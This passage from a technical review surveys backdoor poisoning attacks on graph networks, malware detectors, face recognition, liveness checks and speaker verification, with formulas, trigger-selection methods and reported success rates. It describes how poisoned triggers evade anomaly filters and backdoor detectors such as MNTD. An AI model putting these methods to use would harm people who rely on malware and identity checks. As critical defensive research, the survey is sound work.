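In a small molecule, even one changed bond may look wrong to a chemist. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, changed the features of a randomly chosen 20% of the nodes and left the edges unchanged. They set each feature to its average over the graph, raised by an offset. The new value had to stay within the range found in the graph and be the right kind of number, such as an integer for an atomic number. The cosine similarity between the graph's old and new features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, also had to stay above a threshold, set at 0.5 in the main experiments.

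The limits on range and type apply to each feature separately, and the similarity limit only compares the graph's features as a whole before and after the change. A combination of acceptable values can therefore be impossible. In the paper's example, two atoms in a ten-atom molecule both receive the values 6, 1, 15.6427 and 9.0303. The last two numbers are coordinates, so the altered molecule has two atoms in the same place.

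The attacker had access to 1% of each data set, or about 11 graphs in the protein data set. The attack succeeded on at least 96.4% of triggered graphs in three data sets, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.64 points. But the earlier attacks did almost as well in the same tests. The fixed subgraph of Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 98.2% of the proteins with a GCN. Yang, De Vel and colleagues had measured a success rate of 33.3% for it on graphs of the same 1,113 proteins, with the same type of network and a higher poisoning rate.

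Differences in the tests may explain part of this gap. Dong and colleagues targeted the larger class, while Yang and colleagues targeted the smaller one. Dong and colleagues also inserted triggers into a quarter of the test graphs, about 56 proteins, but did not say that they excluded graphs already in the target class. If they included those graphs, the success rates are too high.

Changing only edges can be enough for a strong attack, although Dong and colleagues argue that it is not. The fixed subgraph, which changes only edges, succeeded on 98% to 100% of molecules in one data set. Dong and colleagues base their argument on a version of the Graph Trojaning Attack that optimises only the edges, which succeeded on 48% to 62% of the same data. Stealth is therefore a stronger reason than success rate for changing features, but the success rate fell noticeably when Dong and colleagues made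 the attack stealthier by requiring the altered graphs to be more similar to the originals.

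## Experiments on malware detectors

Malware is software written to do harm, such as a virus or a spying app. Many security products use a static detector, which examines a file without running it and so can check a program before the user opens it. The detector first turns the file into a row of numbers, called static features, such as its size, its timestamp and the number of web addresses in it. A classifier trained on rows from malicious and harmless ("benign") files then labels the file as one or the other.

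Dong and colleagues' attack put two atoms in the same place, which shows that acceptable numbers can describe an impossible object. Security researchers call the numbers that a model takes as input the feature space, and the real files behind them the problem space. An attacker can overwrite any number in feature space, but in problem space he has to change the program so that the detector computes the numbers he wants and the program still runs. An attacker who inserts words into a film review doesn't have this difficulty, because a stray "cf" doesn't make the review invalid.

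Attackers also can't choose the labels on their files, because antivirus engines label what outsiders submit. This limits them to clean-label attacks, with the trigger in benign software. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make the engines label benign apps as malicious, but not malware as benign.

### Choosing a trigger with SHAP

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the first backdoor attacks on malware detectors. Its main data set, EMBER, describes each Windows program by 2,351 features. To make a trigger, the attacker chooses a small set of these features and a fixed value for each.

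They chose them with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a model's score for one file among the file's features. If p is the model's estimate of the probability that the file is malware, then

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

where φ₀ is a baseline and each other φ is the contribution of one feature. Suppose the baseline is 0 and three features contribute +2, −3 and +0.5. The total is −0.5, which corresponds to a 38% probability of malware. The second feature did most to make the file look benign.

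To find the influential features, Severi and colleagues added up the size of each feature's contributions over all the files, ignoring the sign. They then compared the values that each chosen feature takes in real files. One of their methods gives a value v the score

1 / c(v) + Σ |φ(v)|

where c(v) is the number of files with that value and the sum runs over the feature's contributions in those files. The attacker takes the value with the lowest score. Such a value is fairly common, but the model draws no strong conclusion from it, so the poisoned files have little existing evidence to outweigh. A simpler method takes the rarest value.

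Both methods choose each value independently, so they can produce a combination that no real file has. Once the trigger had three or four features, none of the original files matched it. Severi and colleagues therefore designed a third method, Combined. It picks the feature that points most strongly towards "benign" and a common benign value for it, discards all files without that value, and repeats the search among the rest. Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of real files contained the trigger, which makes the poisoned files hard to tell from ordinary ones.

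### Results on Windows programs

The EMBER training set has 600,000 labelled files, half of them malware. Severi and colleagues attacked two classifiers trained on it, LightGBM and a four-layer neural network. LightGBM adds up the results of 100 small decision trees, each of which sorts files by a series of yes-or-no questions about single features. Without an attack, LightGBM missed 1.7% of the malware in the test set and the network missed 1.1%.

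In the first experiments, the attacker could set any feature to any value found in benign files. He put the trigger into 6,000 benign files, which is 1% of the training set. The table shows how much triggered malware the backdoored models still detected, so low numbers mean a successful attack.

| Features in the trigger (1% poisoned) | LightGBM, independent values | LightGBM, Combined | Neural network, independent values | Neural network, Combined |
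|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 54.3% | – | – |
| 8 | 2.8% | 23.7% | – | – |
| 16 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 36.8% | 11.1% |
| 32 | – | – | 20.4% | 5.1% |
| 128 | – | – | 1.7% | 0.8% |

A trigger using eight of the 2,351 features hid almost all malware from LightGBM. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. With a 16-feature trigger, 1,500 poisoned files (0.25% of the training data) reduced detection of malware carrying the trigger to 2.5%.

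The neural network was harder to attack and needed a much larger trigger. A likely reason is that a decision tree can isolate a few exact values with a few tests, while the network combines all the features. Adding more poisoned files didn't always strengthen the attack on the network. With independently chosen values and 16 features, detection rose from 21% to 54% as the number of poisoned files grew from 3,000 to 12,000, the opposite of what happened with LightGBM. Severi and colleagues note that the size of the trigger mattered more than the amount of poison, but they don't explain why detection rose.

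These attacks succeeded even with correct labels, which had greatly weakened triggers in text. One reason may be that an independently chosen trigger turns ordinary files into the hard examples that Kirci and Gursoy had to look for. A clean neural network often mistook nearly all benign files for malware once they contained such a trigger. This reason can't explain the success of Combined, whose triggers changed the clean network's accuracy on benign files by only about 0.3 points.

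All the figures count only malware that the clean model detected without the trigger. They don't show how much of it the trigger alone would have hidden from a clean model, a comparison that Shen and colleagues asked for with text classifiers. The missing comparison could matter most for Combined, because it uses values the model already associates with benign software.

### Only 17 features that an attacker can change

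An attacker can't control most of the 2,351 features. Programs contain a huge variety of text fragments and function names, so EMBER uses a formula to assign each one to one of a fixed number of counters. The formula is hard to reverse, so Severi and colleagues discarded the 2,316 features that depend on it. Some of the remaining 35 affect one another. For instance, adding a writable section to a file also raises its total number of sections. Removing such features left 17 that the attacker could set independently.

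With only these 17, the attack was weaker. Severi and colleagues say that an attacker who poisoned 2% of the training set could still match the unrestricted attack at 1% on LightGBM. They also took away the attacker's access to the victim's model:

| Attacker limited to 17 features | Victim | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a surrogate model | LightGBM | 54.5% |
| Trains a surrogate model | Neural network | 56.8% |
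| Can only query the victim's model (1% poisoned) | LightGBM | 44.6% |

The query-only attacker estimates the SHAP values by sending the model many inputs, which takes a lot of computing time. This attacker should do slightly worse than one with full access. But in the runs that Severi and colleagues used to test defences, LightGBM still detected 55.8% of triggered malware when the attacker had full access and used the same method and amount of poison. The results evidently vary a good deal between runs, so a difference of ten points between two of these attackers may mean little.

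A still weaker attacker, who had a surrogate model and a fifth of the training data, used the stealthier Combined method. Poisoning 1% of the training set lowered LightGBM's detection by about 11 points, and poisoning 4% (24,000 files) lowered it by about 40 points.

Severi and colleagues then altered 200 real programs, half of them malware, and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computer for monitoring what a program does. They couldn't add the trigger designed for LightGBM to a quarter of the benign programs, usually because the files were already larger than the size it required. The rest kept their benign label. The sandbox classed 93 of the 100 original malware files as malicious, but only 47 could be given the LightGBM trigger and still behave maliciously. For the neural network's trigger, the number was 44.

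The detection rates above were measured on tables of features, so they include malware that couldn't have carried the trigger or would have stopped working with it. A malware author can partly avoid this problem by writing new programs to fit the trigger.

The number of poisoned files may be a larger obstacle. According to Severi and colleagues, companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs to train a good detector, so poisoning 1% of them would take at least 100,000 files. Their experiments kept the training set the same size, so they can't show whether the attack needs a certain percentage of the data or a certain number of files. Souly and colleagues later tested this question on language models.

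### PDF documents and Android apps

Severi and colleagues repeated the attack on two other kinds of file, using 30 features and the Combined method. The PDF data set has 10,000 documents, half of them malicious, with 135 features each. Here they changed the documents themselves and recomputed the features, so the results include any side effects of the changes. Poisoning 1.5% of the training set lowered detection of triggered documents to 21.1% on average. At lower rates the results varied widely over 50 runs, perhaps because the data set is small and the editing software failed on some documents.

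The Android data set contains 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps. Each app has more than 545,000 features, each recording whether the app has some property, such as asking for a certain permission. To keep the apps working, the experimenters only added properties, which they chose from the permissions and hardware components that an app can declare. They computed SHAP values on a surrogate with 991 features and then attacked a linear classifier that used the full feature set. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the classifier still detected 42.9% of triggered malware. Its accuracy on ordinary apps fell by no more than 0.03%.

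The method worked on three file formats and four types of classifier, but how well it worked depended heavily on how many features the attacker could safely change.

### Jigsaw Puzzle

The backdoors that Severi and colleagues planted hide any malware that contains the trigger, whoever wrote it. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that a malware author has little reason to protect anyone else's work. A backdoor that protects only the author's own malware should also change the model less and so be harder to detect.

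Their trigger switches on a set of yes-or-no features in an Android app. Write m for a list with a 1 for each feature in the trigger and a 0 for every other feature. The attacker looks for the m that minimises

5 · L(own) + L(other) + L(benign) + λ · (number of 1s in m)

Each L is the model's loss on apps with the trigger. L(own) is low if the model classifies the attacker's malware as benign, L(other) if it still detects everyone else's malware, and L(benign) if it still classifies benign apps as benign. The factor of 5 prioritises protecting the attacker's own malware, and the last term keeps the trigger small.

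The attacker needs a backdoored model to evaluate a trigger, but training that model requires a trigger. His program therefore alternates between slightly improving the trigger and retraining a local model with it. Finally, he discards the local model and adds the trigger to benign apps that the victim will use for training.

The poisoned data contains no malware, so the victim's model is never trained on an example of the family it is supposed to let through. But malware by one author tends to share many features, and Yang and colleagues compare these features and the trigger to matching pieces of a jigsaw. The trigger alone moves an app only part of the way towards a "benign" classification, but combined with the family's shared features, it should be enough to change the result.

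The data consisted of 134,759 benign apps and 14,775 malicious ones from 2015 and 2016, belonging to 400 malware families. The victim was a neural network with 10,000 features. The attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. Yang and colleagues tried to protect ten families in turn, including these:

| Protected family | Malware samples | Features in the trigger | Success on the protected family | Success on other malware |
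|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 20 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 18 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 23 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 117 | 23 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 47 | 74.2% | 12.3% |

Accuracy on apps without the trigger hardly changed. The backdoor was selective for some malware families but much less selective for others. Cussul and Tencentprotect resemble other malware, so a trigger that completes their pattern also completes the patterns of many other samples. Airpush samples usually have many suspicious features, and a small trigger may not outweigh them.

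With a tenth of the training data, the attacker still protected 95.0% of Mobisec samples, but only 49.4% of Tencentprotect samples. When the victim's training set included two-thirds of the family's samples, correctly labelled as malware and without the trigger, the attack's success rate stayed above 88% for all three families tested.

### Why a selective backdoor is hard to find

Yang and colleagues tested whether a defender would notice the backdoor by using a detector called MNTD. MNTD is a classifier trained on thousands of small models, half of them clean and half with random backdoors, to tell the two kinds apart. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

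MNTD scored 0.919 against the Combined attack of Severi and colleagues on Windows programs and 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor in the Android detector. It averaged at most 0.557 against Jigsaw Puzzle in feature space.

Selectivity may not be the only reason MNTD missed these backdoors. It also missed the one for Cussul, which was hardly selective because it let through two-thirds of other malware as well. The Windows comparison also involved far more poison, 4% of the training set compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for Jigsaw Puzzle. And MNTD was trained on random triggers, not on backdoors that protect a single family. A defender who expected such an attack could look for it one family at a time, but Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker could then split his malware into smaller groups with a different trigger for each.

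They also looked at what happens when the trigger has to exist in a real app. They collected pieces of working code from benign apps, each of which switches on a feature the attacker wants. A piece of real code usually switches on other features as well, so the trigger becomes

m + η

where η stands for the side effects. For 7,829 of the 10,000 features, they found no suitable code. The trigger for Tencentprotect grew from 23 features to 53 and still succeeded on 92.0% of the family. Leadbolt's shrank from 18 to 6, and its success fell from 92.7% to 79.1%. MNTD still did little better than guessing, with an average AUC of at most 0.566. The loss is modest compared with what Severi and colleagues saw on Windows programs, probably because Jigsaw Puzzle can use more than 2,000 features and tolerates side effects, while their Windows attack was limited to 17 independent ones.

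### Choosing the trigger's values

Severi and colleagues offered several ways to choose the trigger's values but changed other parts of the attack at the same time. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) held the trigger's features fixed and compared eight ways of choosing their values. It used LightGBM on the 2018 version of EMBER, with 17 changeable features, and the 2024 version, with 19.

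They also compared two ways of choosing the benign files to poison. One picked files at random, as in earlier attacks. The other, from a 2025 attack called Poisoning Malware-Similar Benignware, picked benign files that resemble malware. In each case they poisoned 1% of the training set and then checked how many of the poisoned files a standard filter for unusual data would flag. These are six of the eight methods:

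| How the attacker chooses values | Success, 2018 data: random files → malware-like files | Success, 2024 data: random files → malware-like files | Malware-like poisoned files flagged, 2018 and 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest value | 77.7% → 97.9% | 15.7% → 99.1% | 100%; 100% |
| Common value with little influence | 69.7% → 98.9% | 15.4% → 99.0% | 99.7%; 100% |
| The same, but values must occur together | 28.8% → 79.3% | 11.4% → 98.9% | 1.1%; 10.3% |
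| Combined | 46.9% → 86.9% | 7.2% → 72.3% | 0%; 2.6% |
| High but not extreme value (95th percentile) | 45.6% → 93.7% | 9.7% → 92.7% | 6.3%; 29.1% |
| Values of a typical benign file | 5.8% → 42.7% | 2.7% → 67.2% | 0%; 0% |

The most successful triggers are also the easiest to detect. Even an attack with a 99% success rate leaves no backdoor if a filter removes every poisoned file before training. Triggers made of values that occur together in real benign files get past the filter much more often, and on the 2024 data they were almost as successful. The same method was unreliable on the 2018 data, where its success rate averaged 79.3% over three runs with a standard deviation of 19 points.

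The choice of files made an even bigger difference. On the 2024 data, no method exceeded 17.4% success with randomly chosen files, so the attack of Severi and colleagues, which used random files, would barely work on that data. With malware-like files, the same triggers succeeded at least 67% of the time. This matches Kirci and Gursoy's result for texts that are hard for a model to classify.

Given the low figures, most of the effect seems to come from the backdoor. If the chosen values were enough on their own to make malware look benign, success would have been high whichever files the attacker poisoned.

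Utomo and colleagues used 120,000 training files from 2018, so poisoning 1% meant 1,200 files, a fifth of the 6,000 in the earlier Windows experiments. The attack was at least as strong, so the share of poisoned files may matter more here than their number. However, the two studies used different versions of EMBER, and only an experiment that varies the amount of clean data could show whether this is true. Utomo and colleagues also worked only in feature space and built no programs.

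### Making benign files look like malware

An attacker who lacks enough benign files that resemble malware can make them with the attack in *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The target is a detector that its owner will soon update with newly collected files. The attacker can submit files to the current version and see how malicious it rates them. He adds content to a benign program without affecting how it runs, keeps the variations that raise the rating, and repeats this until the detector classifies the program as malware. He then adds the trigger and submits the program for the next round of training.

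The detector gave a sample of the finished files an average malware score of about 0.85, so it had a large error to correct when trained on their true label. When Xin and colleagues added random content without optimising it, the attack worked no better than with the trigger alone. Kozák and Jureček (2025) found a related effect in poisoning without a backdoor. In their paper, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, benign files altered to look malicious harmed a detector more than altered malware did.

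RAMP targets two neural networks, MalConv and MalConvGCG, that read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of features. The training set had 32,000 files. The table gives averages over five runs for the trigger alone and for two versions of RAMP that differ in where they add content.

| Poisoning rate | MalConv, trigger alone | MalConv, RAMP | MalConvGCG, trigger alone | MalConvGCG, RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
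| 1% (320 files) | 5.5% | 73.0%; 65.4% | 9.6% | 13.7%; 13.9% |
| 5% | 20.1% | 76.7%; 70.5% | 10.3% | 22.5%; 14.8% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 72.8%; 76.9% | 26.7% | 45.6%; 37.6% |

On MalConv, 320 poisoned files with RAMP produced a much higher attack success rate than 3,200 with the trigger alone. Xin and colleagues claim more than 90% success at a poisoning rate of 1%. Individual runs reached that level, but the averages are 65% to 73%, with standard deviations of about 20 points. On MalConvGCG at the same rate, RAMP's gain of four points is well within the variation between runs. These tests used a random string of bytes as the trigger, and a trigger optimised by an earlier attack worked better. With that trigger, one version of RAMP raised success on MalConvGCG at 1% from 64.6% to 99.8%.

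If a benign file looks like malware to one detector, the antivirus engines that set the labels might also flag it, and the attack would then fail. Xin and colleagues sent 100 poisoned files of each version to VirusTotal, which scans files with many engines. Only 1% triggered alarms from five or more engines, the threshold for malware in the 2024 EMBER data. The figure was 97% when the attacker instead started from pieces of real malware.

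It is less certain that the altered programs still work. Xin and colleagues checked that 1,000 poisoned files of each version still had a valid structure, but they considered it unnecessary to run any. When Severi and colleagues ran malware containing a trigger in a sandbox, more than a third of it no longer behaved maliciously.

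## Experiments on face recognition

An attacker may need only a pair of glasses as the trigger for a face recogniser, whereas a malware author has to build the trigger into a program without breaking it. In identification, a face recogniser is trained on labelled photographs of a fixed list of people and chooses one of them for each new photograph. Each person is a class, so the attack is ordinary classification poisoning with a person as the target class. If it works, the model identifies anyone wearing the trigger as the target.

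### One photograph as the trigger

In 2017, Chen and colleagues imagined a company that replaces its door badges with face recognition. An insider on the team that collects the photographs adds a few pictures of other people under the name of an employee who can enter most rooms. The insider has seen neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

The experiments used about 600,000 stills of 1,283 people from YouTube videos. The attacked model was DeepID, a nine-layer network trained from scratch, which identified 97.83% of ordinary test images correctly. An attack counted as successful only if the model assigned the target a probability above 85%.

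In the first attack, the trigger was a whole photograph. The attacker added five copies of it to the training data, labelled with the target's name. Each copy had random noise that changed every colour value by up to 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The trained model assigned the photograph and all 20 new noisy copies to the target in all ten repetitions. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, and other photographs did not trigger the backdoor.

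Chen and colleagues had in mind an attacker who uses a picture of his own face and then walks up to the camera. But a new picture of the same face, in a different pose or light, differs from the original far more than a noisy copy does. The experiment shows that a network can learn one photograph from five copies, but not that the system would let the attacker in when he stood in front of the camera.

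Five poisoned images also make up a much larger share of the target's images than of the full set of 600,000. In each pass through the data, the training program drew 90 images per person, however many that person had. The average person had about 470, so five poisoned images made up roughly 1% of the images drawn under an average target's name, and 57 would make up about 11%.

### Patterns and glasses

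A trigger that works on any face has to be a pattern the attacker can add to many photographs. Chen and colleagues blended a pattern k into a photograph x:

x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x

With α at 0.02, the pattern is a faint watermark, and with α at 1 it replaces the photograph. The attacker can use a low α in the poisoned images, which somebody might inspect, and a high α when using the backdoor. One pattern was a picture of Hello Kitty and another was random coloured dots.

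Blending changes the whole picture, which a person in front of a camera cannot do. Chen and colleagues therefore also pasted images of glasses onto the faces, either opaque or blended in at α = 0.2.

| Trigger in the poisoned images | Trigger at test time | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, α = 0.02 | α = 0.2 | 115 | 83.0% |
| Random dots, α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | 115 | 97.4% |
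| Purple sunglasses, medium, opaque | Opaque | 57 | about 90% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium, α = 0.2 | Opaque | 57 | above 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, medium, α = 0.2 | Opaque | 115 | 22.1% |
| Black-framed glasses, large, α = 0.2 | Opaque | 57 | 7.3% |

The paper's best-known claim, that around 50 poisoned images give over 90% success, comes from the experiment with purple sunglasses. The faint black frames needed about ten times as many images for the same result, perhaps because they cover less of the face. With 577 poisoned images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with every pair of glasses.

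Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, a network other researchers had trained on 2.6 million clean photographs, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. Five copies of a single photograph were still enough for the attack to work, and the random dots reached 99.9% success with only 11 images. But the faint purple sunglasses now needed 1,154 images to reach 95.1%. Clean pre-training made some triggers much harder to plant, but it made at least one easier.

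### Real glasses on real people

For the physical test, five friends of the researchers put on a real pair of sunglasses and a real pair of reading glasses, and the researchers photographed each of them from five angles. They then left out one person at a time. They poisoned the training data with the other four people's 20 photographs and up to 180 digitally edited ones, and tested the model on the five photographs of the person left out, whose face was not in the training data.

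The results depended heavily on the wearer. With the sunglasses, two people reached 100% success after 40 poisoned images, while the other three stayed below 100% after 200. The reading glasses worked less well. After 80 poisoned images, the success rate was at least 20% for everyone, meaning at least one of each person's five photographs worked. Success was generally higher when the glasses were opaque in the edited images, but one wearer of the reading glasses did not exceed 40% with 200 poisoned images.

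Some photographs triggered the backdoor even though they showed little more than the side of the glasses. Chen and colleagues conclude that everyone has at least one angle that triggers it, and call the threat severe. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one such angle. With five photographs per person, though, each photograph changes that person's success rate by 20 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of how often an attacker would get through.

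### Why a physical trigger can fail

An attacker who edits a digital image can put an identical trigger in the same place every time. In front of a camera, the trigger shifts, shrinks with distance and may be partly out of sight. In 2020, *Trembling triggers* measured how much this variation affects the attack. It tested a backdoored version of VGG-Face that other researchers had released. The trigger was a square pattern, and the model identified 89% of triggered images as the target.

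Moving the square, shrinking it or covering parts of it lowered the attack's success rate, and shrinking had a much larger effect than enlarging. Sharpening or softening the trigger made almost no difference, while raising its contrast increased the success rate. Tests with physical triggers in front of a camera followed the same pattern. The attacker supplied the model and had designed the trigger around its weights, so a trigger planted only through data might respond differently.

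One remedy is to train the model on the variation. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) describes an attack that poisons the data with photographs of people wearing accessories and applies physical transformations to those photographs before each round of training. An attacker who only contributes data can't transform the photographs between rounds, but could submit already transformed copies.

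### Seven objects and ten volunteers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran the largest of these tests with real objects in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and the rest with one of seven objects as the trigger. They retrained the last layers of three pre-trained networks on these faces, with falsely labelled photographs making up 25% of the training set. In a harder test, the training set also contained photographs of 65 public figures. The attacker could poison only the volunteers' photographs, and the target was one of the public figures.

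| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | VGG16, attacker controls 10 of 75 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Coloured dots | 100% | 96% | 98% | 85% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 68% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | – |

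These rates are higher and steadier than those for the real glasses in 2017. One reason may be that the test photographs showed the same ten people as the poisoned ones, whereas Chen and colleagues tested on a stranger. A clean model also gave the target's name to 10% of the photographs, probably because one in ten showed the target. Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is true of most objects on VGG16, but on DenseNet the dots lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 90% and the earrings lowered it to 63%.

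The earrings failed because people wear them away from the centre of the face. A map of the image regions that the network relied on highlighted the centre of the face, even in a model trained on the earring trigger. When the experimenters digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered the rate from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana off lowered it from 98% to 72%. An attacker therefore has to choose an object that sits in the region the model already relies on, but still has many to choose from.

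Poor image quality offered little protection against the backdoors. Blur, compression and noise sometimes noticeably lowered accuracy on ordinary faces, but the sunglasses and bandana still worked as triggers.

Wenger and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs photographs of people wearing the real trigger. They pasted sunglasses and bandanas into the training images, then tested the models on people wearing real ones. The attack succeeded about as often as when the triggers were pasted into the test images too. Chen and colleagues had found that their attack with faint glasses needed both edited and real photographs. The difference may come from the faintness of their glasses, or again from testing on strangers.

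The 25% poisoning rate is at least several hundred times the rates used in 2017, but the number of poisoned photographs is similar. The training set had only about 430 clean photographs, so a 25% rate means roughly 140 poisoned ones, compared with 40 to 200 in the earlier physical test. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found in language models, but the comparison is loose because the networks and training methods differ.

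Later work widened the range of triggers. Raj, Pal and Arora (2021), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, planted backdoors in DeepID with 50 accessories, including hats, bow ties and fake moustaches, and reached about 99% success on edited images. They also made backdoors that activate only when a person wears two accessories together. Their method for finding the trigger in a trained model sometimes found an accessory that the attacker had not used but that also activated the backdoor. Chen and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0% for every wrong pair of glasses, but they may not have tried the pairs that would have worked. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes an attack whose trigger is subtle make-up.

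### Fixed lists and deployed systems

A face recognition model that chooses from a fixed list of people has to be retrained whenever someone is added. According to *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), most earlier work on backdoors in face recognition attacked models of this kind, while modern systems use a network called a feature extractor to turn each face into an embedding. The system enrols a new user by storing the embedding of their face, and later checks whether a new face's embedding is close enough to the stored one. The people in the extractor's training set are generally not the people who use the system.

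The insider with the badge photographs therefore can't plant a backdoor if the company only stores embeddings, because no model trains on the photographs he adds. He would have to poison the data used to train the extractor, and his target may not appear in that data. Attacks on people absent from training need a different design.

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls poisoning the training data "far from feasible" because attackers usually don't know the systems they face. The 2017 experiments are partial evidence against this, since the attacker in them knew nothing about the model. But the attacker still needed a way to get photographs into the training set, and how hard that is depends on where the data come from. Le Roux and colleagues point out that builders of face recognition systems commonly get data and trained models from outside suppliers.

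### Backdoors in the liveness check

The anti-spoofing check in a modern system is still an ordinary classifier. A recogniser should recognise a face in any light and pose, so it will usually also recognise it in a printed photograph or on a phone screen. Unattended systems therefore first run a separate anti-spoofing model, which labels each image "live" or "spoof" and passes only the live ones to the recogniser.

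A backdoor in the liveness check can defeat the whole system even if the recogniser is intact. The attacker holds up a picture of an enrolled user, the check wrongly passes it as live, and the recogniser correctly identifies the user in the picture, so the system accepts the attacker as that user.

Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019) presented an early attack of this kind in *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*. Their trigger was a regular variation in the brightness of a video, designed to survive being shown on a screen and filmed again. It worked best with false labels. In *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) kept the labels correct and used a fainter flicker, only in the blue part of the picture. Their training set had 410 live videos and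 about 1,200 spoofs, and they put the trigger into some of the live ones.

| Live videos poisoned | Success, random videos | Success, videos hardest to recognise as live | Success, hardest videos, altered to hide signs of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 48.2% | 25.3% |
| 30% | 4.9% | 79.2% | 99.4% |
| 40% | 6.8% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 27.2% | 100% | 99.1% |

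As with texts and malware, hard examples were far more useful to the attacker than random ones when the poisoned examples kept their correct labels. Poisoning 30% of the live videos (123 videos, or about 8% of the training set) lowered clean accuracy from 99% to about 97%. The flicker was stronger at test time than in the poisoned videos.

Guo and colleagues also tested a clean recogniser, which identified every face correctly from among 50 enrolled people, with and without the flicker. The trigger that fools the check therefore doesn't interfere with recognition. But they tested the check and the recogniser on different videos and added the flicker digitally, so no single spoof passed through the complete system in front of a camera.

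Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, used one particular spoof as the trigger, much as Chen and colleagues had used one particular photograph. The attacker picks an image of a face on a screen and hides that face's features in photographs of live people, using a network originally designed to disguise people's identity. The network learns to move each photograph's embedding towards the spoof's while keeping the photograph almost unchanged to a human viewer. The attacker then replaces some of the live images in the training set with the altered photographs, which are still correctly labelled "live". The model should learn to treat the hidden features as a sign that a face is live.

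The experiments tested two detectors, STDN and PatchNet, on two public collections of videos. The error in the table is the average of two rates, the share of live faces that the detector rejects and the share of spoofs that it accepts. The second rate is for the type of spoof that the detector accepts most often.

| Data and conditions | Detector | Poisoning rate | Error before → after | Success on the chosen spoof |
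|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, trained on prints and tested on screens | STDN | 50% | 12.7% → 19.1% | 100% |
| SiW, changing poses and expressions | PatchNet | 60% | 2.6% → 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, unfamiliar cameras | PatchNet | 80% | 8.4% → 8.0% | 43.3% |

Iwamatsu and colleagues call this a realistic threat, but the poisoning rates are very high. The attacker replaces only live images, so the rates are presumably shares of those, and someone who controls half or more of them effectively controls the data set. In the first row, the error rose by half, although the paper describes it as almost unchanged. That detector had also never seen a face on a screen during training, which may have made it easier to fool with a screen image. Under the conditions of the second row, the attack worked on STDN only when the detector's ordinary accuracy also fell.

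Success here also means that one chosen spoof gets through. To impersonate somebody, the attacker would have to choose a spoof of that person before the victim trains the spoof detector. Iwamatsu and colleagues did not test a face recogniser behind the anti-spoofing check. Le Roux and colleagues studied complete systems, in 20 configurations and 15 attack scenarios, and found that a backdoor in just one model can compromise the whole system. That model can be the extractor, the anti-spoofing check or the detector that locates the face. Their main scenario also requires an accomplice who enrols while wearing the trigger.

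## Experiments on speaker and face verification

A bank that checks callers' voices can't retrain a network for every new customer, so it uses verification. The caller claims an identity, and the system decides whether the new recording and the stored ones come from the same person.

The builder first trains a network on recordings of many speakers. The network turns each recording x into an embedding f(x), and training moves the embeddings of one speaker close together and those of different speakers apart. When a new customer enrols with n recordings, the system stores the average of their embeddings as a template:

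v = (1/n) · Σ f(x_i)

Later, it accepts a recording x as that customer's if

s( f(x), v ) > T

where s is a measure of similarity, usually cosine similarity, and T is a threshold. If T is 0.75, a recording with a similarity of 0.8 gets in and one with 0.6 does not. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers. Experimenters therefore report the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the system makes both mistakes equally often. It does the job that clean accuracy does for a classifier.

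The person the attacker wants to impersonate usually enrols after training, so the attacker has no target class to write on the poisoned examples.

### A different tone for each group of voices

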